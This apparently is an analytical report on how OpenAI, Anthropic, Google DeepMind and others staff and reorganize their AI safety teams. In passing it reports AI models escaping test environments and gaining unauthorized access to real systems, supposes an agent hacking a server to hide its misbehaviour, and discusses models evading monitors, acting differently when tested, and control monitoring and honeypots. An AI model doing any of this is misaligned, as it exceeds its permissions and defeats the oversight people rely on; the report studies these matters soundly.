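Anthropic told Axios that it had hundreds of people dedicated to safety, which could mean 200 or 900 and may include analysts, engineers and researchers. Google DeepMind's figure covers one team. When Shah estimated Google's spending on that team, he left out colleagues who worked on AI governance or on making models more robust, though another company might well count them as safety staff.

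Shah also thought that Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than his own, and that OpenAI's had varied drastically as people left. These are a competitor's guesses from almost two years ago, and they can't show which company takes safety most seriously, or even how any of them divides its staff between research and operations.

### AI systems as safety staff

Head counts also leave out a growing share of the work, because AI systems now do much of the first review. OpenAI's monitor, for example, examined more than ten million coding-agent sessions in five months. At ten minutes per session, reviewing just ten million of them in that time would have taken about 1,900 people working full-time.

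Human reviewers therefore spend more of their time supervising automated reviewers. Anthropic wants its cyber analysts to know how to write prompts for content review and to tell engineers when a detection model makes mistakes. OpenAI expects its analysts to use the company's own AI and look for more work to automate. According to *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, OpenAI plans to turn its successful AI-assisted safety work into products for other developers.

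The companies still want people for cases that are new, ambiguous or especially serious. OpenAI's analysts take charge when a case depends on a difficult reading of the law or company policy. Its program managers track the risks, safeguards and unsettled decisions before each launch, according to OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety*. Some of this work may be easier to automate than it looks. Google warns that if a service regularly needs complicated human judgment, its design may be at fault.

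AI is taking over research tasks too, including some outside Project Zero's search for software flaws. Anthropic's alignment researchers are trying to build a system that can speed up alignment research, and they also test jailbreaks written by language models. People at Safeguards Labs still choose the questions and decide when to abandon an idea. AI could also help with those decisions, but researchers would need good reason to trust it, since a misaligned assistant might produce convincing but wrong research.

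Automated review raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI's oversight team wants to train models on what its monitors find while keeping the monitors independent, because otherwise a model might learn to avoid being flagged instead of behaving better. People can check for this by reading some of the sessions that the monitors classified as harmless.

Staff who respond to incidents will need regular practice to do it well. Google has found that engineers who rarely deal with live problems can become overconfident or lose confidence, and may not discover what they have forgotten until an incident. Google tries to put every reliability engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, and it runs drills.

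## OpenAI: separate safety teams, then integration into research

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff so often that it has tried most of the ways a company could combine the two models. In 2023 it had separate teams for present, new and future AI systems, and by July 2026 it had put safety and research under one executive. These changes are unusually well documented because many people have left and explained why, and because current and former insiders testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

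### Three teams for present, new and future models

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. The company gave up looking for a replacement and had divided the work among three teams by December, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023).

| Team | Task | Main output | Leaders | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Safe use of models that customers already have | Guardrails and evaluations | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke from 2024 | Operations, with some research |
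| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from new models | Tests of dangerous abilities; the Preparedness Framework | Aleksander Mądry at first, Dylan Scandinaro from February 2026 | A mixture |
| Superalignment | Control of future systems more capable than people | Papers and training methods | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Research |

Superalignment was the most purely research-focused of the three groups. The systems it worried about didn't exist, so its researchers used stand-ins. In an experiment they published in December 2023, they trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, which represented a human supervisor who makes mistakes. The strong model usually did better than its supervisor, though worse than it would have done with correct labels. As expected, the staff running ChatGPT that month had no use for this result.

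Safety Systems looked after products already in use, so its work was mostly operations. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Heidecke's work there also covered rule-based rewards, which grade a model's answers during training against written rules. It also covered evaluations of dangerous abilities, which sounds like Preparedness's job, so the teams evidently overlapped.

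Like other evaluators, the Preparedness team both invented new tests and, before each launch, ran existing ones. In May 2024, staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). That may be enough time to run existing tests, but it is hardly enough to invent a new one or find out what a surprising result means.

The team's leadership was also unstable. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work, but he later left the post. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026. The Preparedness Framework outlasted all these changes, probably because it was a set of written rules, which a new leader can take over more easily than a research agenda that depends on one person's judgment.

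This division kept urgent cases from taking up the Superalignment researchers' time, since they had no queue of alerts to handle. But they had to hand their results to another team before the results could protect anyone, and they still competed with the rest of the company for computing power.

### The pledge to Superalignment

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Alignment researchers need a lot of computing power because they train and test large models. Without enough, they have to wait for access or work on smaller models, which may not behave like the ones they are worried about.

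OpenAI didn't keep the pledge. By May 2024, Fortune (2024) had reported its failure to provide the promised computing power. In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share at about 1–2%. According to Tech Brew, the magazine's investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. Both men had clashed with Sam Altman, which is a reason for some caution about the wider story.

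The two percentages may not be shares of the same total. OpenAI pledged a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, and its total kept growing. If the total had doubled, full delivery would have been 10% of the new total:

20% × 1/2 = 10%

If OpenAI had delivered everything it promised, the total would have had to grow tenfold for that share to shrink to 2%, or twentyfold for it to shrink to 1%. OpenAI dissolved the team only ten months after announcing it, so growth probably explains some of the gap but not most of it. A more generous explanation is that the company meant to supply more in later years, but it never published a schedule, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was late or had broken its promise.

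Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left without criticizing OpenAI, but Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time. Leike led OpenAI's purest research group, but he also thought the company's operations work was too weak. He wanted it to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, and his list of neglected subjects included security and monitoring.

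OpenAI said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research organization so that they would no longer be cloistered, according to Holmes, a reporter at The Information. This argument is reasonable, because people who study how to align a model can learn a lot from the people training it, and a method is more likely to be used in the next model if its inventor works near them. Critics thought OpenAI was dispersing a team that had just lost an argument about priorities. Holmes thought they had good reason for doubt, partly because the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that, within weeks, OpenAI also announced a Safety and Security Committee with Altman in charge.

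When OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's members into several groups, its computing pledge became impossible to check. While the team existed, someone could at least ask how many chips it had. Afterward, OpenAI could describe a training run as safety research, capability research or both.

Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months up to August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, told the magazine about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very capable AI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Kokotajlo was right, the company was making safety research less rewarding as well as giving it less computing power.

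### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI also had two small teams that don't fit either model well. Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Like a research group, it chose many of its own questions. It was more like an operations unit in that its advice about the company's readiness was useful only if executives acted on it, but it had no live systems to monitor or launches to approve.

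When Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI closed the advisory team, distributed its staff among other teams, and moved its economic researchers under the company's chief economist. Brundage wrote that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked in AGI Readiness at OpenAI, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the company had been much more focused on research in its early years. Discussing a case involving OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, she said the model itself posed no huge risk, but she wanted processes that the company knew were "being followed reliably", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Operations teams exist to provide that kind of reliability. OpenAI's lawyers also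 got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company.

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on September 25, 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical-sounding company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Promoting a mission is closer to education or internal communications than to the work of a safety research group or operations team.

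By February 2026 OpenAI had moved the Mission Alignment team's seven members to other jobs and made Achiam its "chief futurist". A spokesperson told Ropek that such reorganizations are routine in a fast-moving company. There is little sign that the team, which promoted OpenAI's mission, had taken over Superalignment's experiments, so its closure is better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to discuss its purpose than of its capacity for technical work. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which seems misleading because it makes the closure look like a second retreat from the same research.

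### The merger of July 2026

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company. He listed Safety Systems, Preparedness, an alignment team that helps train the models, a model policy team that writes rules for how the models should behave, and other teams that carry out investigations, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He said other teams had continued some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do.

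Kolter's figure of 200 is the best public figure for OpenAI's safety staff, but it doesn't show whether the number had grown or shrunk, because the 2024 reports of half the safety staff leaving probably concerned a narrower group. The 200 also include people with very different jobs, and Kolter didn't say how many did long-term research.

The managers above these teams were already changing. In March 2026 Altman told staff that he would stop overseeing safety and security directly and concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centers. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, summarizing a report in The Information. OpenAI had expanded Chen's responsibilities a year earlier, according to its *Leadership updates* (2025).

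On July 10 WIRED reported that Chen had written to staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head, reporting to Glaese. The head of safety systems now reported to Altman through two research executives.

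Chen gave speed as a reason, writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

Shorter release cycles might push a company this way because they leave less time to fix problems found in final safety tests. Suppose those tests take two weeks. That is about 8% of a six-month cycle, which has room for a delay after a bad result. In a nine-week cycle the tests take up 22% of the time, and retraining the model after a bad result could take longer than the rest of the cycle. Safety staff who work with the developers from the start may find the problem while it is still easy to fix.

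Although the safety teams now belonged to the research organization, Chen's reasons were operational. Chen wanted safety work to keep up with training and releases, so its schedule would depend on model development. The 2024 move of Superalignment into research brought researchers closer to other researchers, while the 2026 change mostly brought people who tested and protected products closer to the people who built them. Both changes can be called "integration into research", but the second probably made OpenAI's safety work as a whole more like operations.

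aidatumpoint, a critic of the reorganization, wrote in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that the new structure mattered more than the exact number of safety leaders who had left (five or six in two years, depending on how one counts). The Next Web cited other critics who worried that a safety team inside research would have less independence and less influence over launches.

Glaese's background partly answers these concerns. She had already been responsible for some of this work as head of alignment, so OpenAI gave its safety teams to someone with safety experience. But in arguing for the merger, Chen took the faster pace as given. If quicker releases had made safety work harder, OpenAI could also have responded by slowing them, and in August it did slow down for a while.

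Several senior staff left after the merger. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, left in July. By mid-August, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left, Bakalar after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also cites WIRED's report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy reorganization" just as those models turned out to be escaping their test environments.

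### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report on August 18, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain.

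The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story, and The Next Web, which had repeated it, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. OpenAI and the newspaper agree, though, that specialists are now responsible for the separate risks and report to the head of all safety work. Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower job studying AI systems that help build better AI systems.

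So the argument is partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI can fairly say that Preparedness still exists if three specialists meet every week, apply the same framework and share a manager, but the Financial Times' word is closer to the truth if each of them spends nearly all week with a different group of developers. The difference would matter in cases that involve more than one subject. For example, an agent that hacks a server to hide its own misbehavior is a problem for both the cyber specialist and whoever studies alignment. If the two work separately, each might assume that the other is dealing with it, whereas a central team would be responsible for the whole case.

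OpenAI's aim was again deeper integration, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The Next Web reported that the company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. Altman had also told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. He may not have meant work on catastrophic risk, but an employee in a small safety team might well have wondered whether he did.

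There is a good case for the new arrangement. People can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. A biologist who works beside the developers can notice a dangerous ability during training and help design the safeguard, instead of sending a report to people who have already moved on to the next model. This is close to a hybrid team, with one person responsible for a danger from the first test to the working safeguard.

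The argument against this arrangement is that no single group may be comparing the risks. The labels "High" and "Critical" are useful only if they mean roughly the same thing for biology as for hacking, and specialists in different teams could start applying them differently without noticing. The specialists could also become too sympathetic to the developers they see every day. Jain can correct for this, but also has to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

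Early evidence about the new arrangement was mildly encouraging. In August OpenAI judged that Astra's hacking ability had reached the Critical level and slowed the model down, the kind of decision the framework is meant to produce. The Next Web points out that the team most associated with such decisions no longer existed in its old form by then, and that OpenAI hadn't said who made this decision. The decision may have relied on tests and thresholds that the old team had built.

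### Computing power and staff after the break-in

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's leaders began to talk about resources for safety again. Altman said in August that it was "a good time to slow down". Besides the two-week pause in training Astra, the company had put a larger training run for a later model on hold. In remarks quoted on the blog thezvi, Altman said it had also shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. The same month he told TIME that OpenAI had made "some missteps", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

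Brockman made similar claims in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that much of the computing power behind Astra had gone into safety and alignment, and that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. He called this "a cultural change in a lot of ways, an operational change", because teams now had to work together much more closely and to higher standards. When asked why OpenAI hadn't done it sooner, he said earlier models would have been much less help in finding weaknesses.

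Neither Altman nor Brockman said what share of computing power safety now gets. "A lot" could be more than Superalignment ever had, and probably is if it includes constant monitoring of models in use. But monitoring takes more computing power as people use the models more, so devoting a large amount to it doesn't mean that OpenAI has more capacity for long experiments. Separate figures for monitoring and research would be more useful than another pledge of a single percentage. The only number Brockman gave was about engineers doing security work, which is operations.

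In October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni; David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and called for nuclear-style safeguards (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI said it had not abandoned its safety commitments (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues did not recommend separating safety from research again. These three researchers, at least, seem to have considered the rules on sharing information a more pressing problem than how OpenAI organized its safety work.

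### What the record shows about cause

The order of events doesn't support the simple account in which commercial pressure led OpenAI to break up its safety teams and the breakups drove people away.

| Episode | Order of events | What happened to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Leaders resigned, then OpenAI dissolved the team | Both left |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Resignation and closure came together | Left |
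| Mission Alignment, by February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned the team | Took a new title, then left by August |
| Safety Systems, July 2026 | The merger came first, then news of the departure | Left |
| Preparedness, July 2026 | OpenAI divided the work among specialists | Stayed in a narrower job |

Superalignment may have closed because it had lost its leaders. That can't explain what happened to Mission Alignment or Preparedness, whose leaders were still there. Heidecke may have left because of the merger, or OpenAI may have planned the merger knowing that he wanted to leave.

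Leike and Brundage publicly explained why they left, and there is no good reason to doubt them. But people who leave contentedly seldom write long posts about it, so the public record contains more complaints than a survey of all former safety staff would. OpenAI's explanations are biased in the other direction, particularly just before a stock market listing.

Leaders outside safety were leaving too. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August, including Brad Lightcap, who had been both finance chief and operating chief. Showing that safety work was a special reason for leaving would require comparing the departure rate among safety managers with the rate among other managers of similar rank.

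The effect of commercial pressure is even harder to isolate because the pressure was always there. It may explain why OpenAI gave safety teams less than they wanted, as Leike believed, but not why the company closed one team in February and divided another in July. Chen's reason, faster releases, is partly commercial, so even the company's preferred explanation doesn't separate good management from competition to sell better models.

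It is also impossible to tell from the record whether the mergers made OpenAI's models safer. The July merger didn't cause the Hugging Face break-in, since one team had already seen the agents' message board in May. Supporters of integration could cite the failure to pass that warning on as a reason to bring teams closer together, while supporters of the old Preparedness team could cite it as a reason to keep one group that sees everything.

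The clearest harm from these reorganizations is lost time, which probably affects research groups more than operations teams. Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about sixteen. Preparedness kept its original form for roughly two and a half years, but under several leaders. When an operations team changes managers, it still receives alerts and follows its written rules. A research group that lasts ten months may finish one or two substantial projects, and its members then have to persuade a new manager that the next one is worth the computing power.

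## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic has research teams, a separate Safeguards organization, and small hybrid teams between the two. Google DeepMind has one main research group for severe risks, which has been moving closer to the company's products. Most of the evidence about both companies comes from their own web pages and hiring posts, which describe a team's purpose better than how well it works.

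### Research and Safeguards at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Research*, the company's overview of its work, lists five teams. Alignment studies the risks of AI models and looks for ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Interpretability tries to understand how large language models work internally. Neither team's work has an end date or belongs to a particular product, so both fit the research-group model well. The Frontier Red Team studies what AI means for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research studies its effects on work and productivity.

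In 2026 Anthropic brought these last three teams together in the Anthropic Institute, under its co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic wants the institute to tell the public what the company learns from building its models, including things only a developer can know. The Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, is a slightly odd fit for this public role. If a launch depends on the team's results, someone inside the company needs them by a fixed date, whether or not they are ready to publish.

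Alignment Science and the Frontier Red Team each have a blog for their findings, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*. Senior researchers also seem to have some freedom to criticize the company. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's comments, City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. One example doesn't show how far that freedom goes or whether junior staff have it.

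Anthropic's Safeguards team does most of the company's operations work. It writes the Usage Policy, which says what people may do with Claude, and asks outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test the policy with difficult prompts. For the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give outdated information. Safeguards then added a banner that sent users with questions about the election to TurboVote, a reliable source. A research group might have gone on to study why a model presents outdated information as current, but the banner was enough for that election.

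The Safeguards team also schedules its work around the company's launch dates. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff found that it could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, they built new ways to detect this and an option to switch off the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public statement of the company's goals, divides safety work by where the danger comes from rather than by whether the work is research or operations. It defines Safeguards as preventing dangerous *use* of the models, by customers or inside the company, and Alignment as ensuring that the models don't cause harm by themselves. The two distinctions match as long as misuse is a daily problem and misalignment is mostly a future one.

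On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The model was deliberately run without its cyber safeguards for the test, so the protections that Anthropic's Safeguards team runs for customers couldn't have stopped it.

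Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Security staff could have fixed the first while researchers studied the others, but because the same events involved both kinds of problem, each group needed to know what the other had found. In September Anthropic also promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behavior instead of waiting for the next system card.

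### The threat-intelligence cycle

Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, which works within Safeguards, investigates serious misuse of Claude. Anthropic describes the work as a cycle of detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting and strengthening.

A case begins when detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners or public sources point to suspicious activity, such as an unusual spike in an account's use. Investigators then work out what the person was doing and how, and try to identify who was behind it if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts involved, then use what they learned to improve Anthropic's classifiers, policies and product safeguards. Anthropic also shares its findings when governments, other investigators or the public should know about a case.

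In this sequence the ban comes after the investigation. Waiting lets investigators learn more about an attacker's methods, but it also gives the attacker more time with Claude. The right delay presumably depends on how serious the harm could be. A company can reasonably watch a spammer for a few days, but it would be foolish to watch someone building a biological weapon for that long just to learn their technique.

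Strengthening classifiers probably does more good than banning an attacker, who can try to open another account. A better classifier may also stop people whom Anthropic has never investigated.

### The Safeguards Research Team

In 2025, after releasing a defense against jailbreaks called Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic set up the Safeguards Research Team. Mrinank Sharma led the initial team of ten. Anthropic announced the team on its Alignment Science blog, but said it would work closely with the wider Safeguards organization, which builds and maintains the protections around Claude. The team's agenda included resistance to jailbreaks, automated red-teaming, and monitoring for both misuse and misalignment. In Anthropic's later roadmap, monitoring falls under both research and operations.

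Anthropic expected the researchers to benefit from working close to operations. They could contribute directly to the company's assessment of likely threats, notice early signs of misalignment and concentrate on the most pressing problems. They would also find out quickly whether their solutions worked, and learn what it takes to put one into a live product.

The first group of benefits would correct academic security research's tendency to overlook simple attacks. The second is hard to get outside a company with millions of users. University researchers can test a new monitor on a benchmark, but they won't get customer complaints about it the next day.

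These were hopes for a new team, and the announcement included no way to check them later, such as a target for how many of the team's methods should reach live systems. The team also faced the usual risk that urgent jailbreaks would take time from longer projects. Anthropic apparently still favored the idea a year later, since by April 2026 it had added a second hybrid team, Safeguards Labs.

Sharma resigned on February 9, 2026, and posted his letter to colleagues on X. "The world is in peril," he wrote, as quoted in Hawley's *A 'World in Peril'* (2026). He said the danger came from a series of connected crises, "not just from AI, or bioweapons". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen at Anthropic "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not say why he was leaving.

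Sharma planned to study for a poetry degree, concentrate on writing and move back to the UK, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Resigns, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’*. The work he listed in the letter included research on sycophancy, defenses Anthropic had put into use against AI-assisted biological threats, and early work on safety cases (summarized in Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*). His account of the job therefore included both research and working protections.

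Some coverage overstated Sharma's role, including the headline of Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026), though the article's text correctly describes him as head of the safeguards research team. His remark about values and actions is serious and comes from someone who knew the company well. But in it he doesn't name a decision he objected to, and it isn't evidence for or against putting researchers next to an operations team.

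### Google DeepMind's safety researchers

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, is the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical ways to prevent existential catastrophes from AI. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes seven areas of work, ranging from mathematical proofs to changes in Google's products.

Causal Alignment is the most theoretical. Its researchers proved that any agent able to do a wide range of tasks well must have learned a model of the world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behavior. They hope to build on this to work out an AI system's beliefs and goals by experiment.

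Amplified Oversight studies how a weak supervisor can train a much stronger system. Most of its work concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue and a less capable judge decides who is right. A dishonest debater can cheat by breaking an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't find the one containing the mistake. In the researchers' newer version, the opponent only has to say how probable each claim is. The dishonest debater then has to point out which of these probabilities is unreasonable, but the confusion it created prevents it from doing so.

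The same group studied people who check AI answers for factual errors. Evidence found by an AI helped them a lot, but seeing the AI's reasoning and confidence as well could make them trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. A company designing its human reviewers' screens could use this result immediately, even though it came from research on supervising superhuman machines.

The Alignment Evaluations researchers build tests for misaligned behavior, including "honeypots", situations that would tempt a misaligned model into sabotage. They draw these from real use so that the model is less likely to notice the test. Shah and Farquhar doubt that honeypots would catch a very competent schemer, but think they might catch an early one. The group also found that Gemini could behave worse when it recognized a test, because it interpreted the test as a measure of its strategic skill. Claude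 Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognized a test, so a developer can't correct for test recognition by assuming that results are always too good.

The interpretability researchers, who gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal, now also do what they call model forensics. They investigate suspicious behavior to find out whether bad intentions caused it. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to avoid shutdown, but the cause turned out to be ambiguous instructions. This work resembles a post-mortem, except that researchers can spend longer on the cause because nobody is waiting for them to restore a service.

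According to *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring*, Google DeepMind formed a separate subteam, Applied Interpretability, with the more practical aim of using information from inside models to make them safer in production. The subteam still planned to do research, but only on problems that stood in the way of using such methods. Of the groups described here, it is the most similar to Anthropic's hybrid teams.

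Another group works on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is misaligned. It has worked with Google's security teams to build systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and it continues to improve the systems' coverage and efficiency. This is operations work, though researchers are among the people responsible for it.

### Closer to Gemini

Shah's team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future dangers. A new area called Deep Alignment now works closely with Gemini's developers to get its methods into the product.

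Shah and Farquhar give three reasons to work on aligning today's models. These models are probably similar to the first ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so progress in aligning them may carry over. Some of their features may also influence later models, so they are worth getting right early. And if the speedup begins soon, a near-future Gemini may be doing the research, and it would already have to be aligned.

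In the hiring announcement from the same month, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) are more cautious about this kind of work. They expect that much of the work on current systems won't carry over to the ones that pose serious risks, and they describe their team's focus on more capable future systems as one of its distinguishing features. They also admit that this focus has probably made them late to useful opportunities with present models.

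These positions are more compatible than they sound. Farquhar and Shah say they typically target a system of roughly human intelligence that dramatically accelerates progress, not a superintelligence. As Gemini approaches that level, research on Gemini increasingly applies to the target system. But the team still has to guess which projects will carry over, which a Gemini developer with a problem to solve this month has less reason to care about.

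Judged by the five earlier questions, Shah's team is still mostly a research group. It has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, and its members could generally choose their own projects in 2025. But Farquhar and Shah expect a growing share of its effort to go into putting research into practice. They also think safety will soon depend on their control measures. Once it does, mistakes in the team's monitors could matter more than mistakes in its papers.

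In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah told Wiblin that working out what safety work to do was a smaller challenge than doing it within the competing constraints of an AI company. If that is right, an engineer who knows how to get an existing safety method into Gemini may help more than a new method would. Other researchers might reasonably disagree, especially those who think nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than people.

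Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how the company should test for severe risks and protect against them, much like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Shah's team did much of the work on the framework when Google published the first version in 2024, but many teams across Google now share that work. Later versions added misalignment, then harmful manipulation, and then a category for less severe risks that need less oversight.

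Shah and Farquhar believe the framework helped Google start building protections well before it needed them. It was especially useful for the probes that detect misuse of Gemini, because installing them meant changing many parts of Google's software. This is the team's assessment of its own work, but the point is sensible because a change that involves many teams is hard to make in the week after an incident.

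DeepMind's operations work is harder to see from outside than Anthropic's. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside summary, lists a Mitigations team whose tasks include banning accounts and training models to refuse harmful requests. Shah and Farquhar say their team contributes to such protections, though less centrally, and most of this work is unpublished.

### The councils and the responsibility team

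Google DeepMind also has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams involved. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as the council's co-leaders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, which focuses on extreme risks from powerful future systems. Both councils review other people's work, so neither is a research group or an operations team. *Responsibility & Safety* is undated, and some of its details may have changed in the summer of 2026.

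Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind in August 2026. He wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that he would keep working on AGI strategy with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and would advise DeepMind's leaders, including Koray Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis works in London and Kavukcuoglu at Google's headquarters in California. Three engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune that power was shifting to headquarters and that Google was partly absorbing the lab (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The three may not represent everyone at DeepMind.

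Later that month, news came that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization as part of a reorganization planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team seems to be separate from Shah's researchers, although the headline calls it an AI safety team.

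The move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy staff. Some people inside the company feared the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access, which may be the most practical concern because a team can't find flaws in a model it sees too late.

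Google made almost the opposite argument in April 2024, when it said in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had also moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety team, where it was putting more money into testing. If closeness to the developers was valuable in 2024, Google needs a good reason for giving some of it up in 2026.

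A team outside DeepMind doesn't answer to the executives who want to release the next Gemini, so it may find it easier to criticize the model. Dealing with governments is also part of responsible AI, and the people who explain Google's safeguards to regulators should understand them. But policy staff also have reasons to prefer good news, especially while trying to persuade a government that new rules are unnecessary. Anthropic announced its institute and the expansion of its Public Policy team together, but gave them different leaders, which may make it easier for the institute to publish findings that are awkward for the company.

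If King's own staff are among the 90, the move would also put one of the Responsibility and Safety Council's two leaders outside the lab whose projects the council reviews.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft's AI Red Team is the best-documented safety team at these three companies. It finds failures and leaves the fixes to product teams, a clearer separation than in Anthropic's Safeguards organization. However, the evidence covers the team's work only up to October 2024 and includes little about the rest of Microsoft's safety staff.

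How Meta organizes its safety work is much less clear. Strauss and colleagues included it in their count of companies' safety papers, so it does publish research, and Axios reported that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing. But it isn't possible to tell from a paper whether the researchers who wrote it also answer alerts, or from an incident who was supposed to prevent it.

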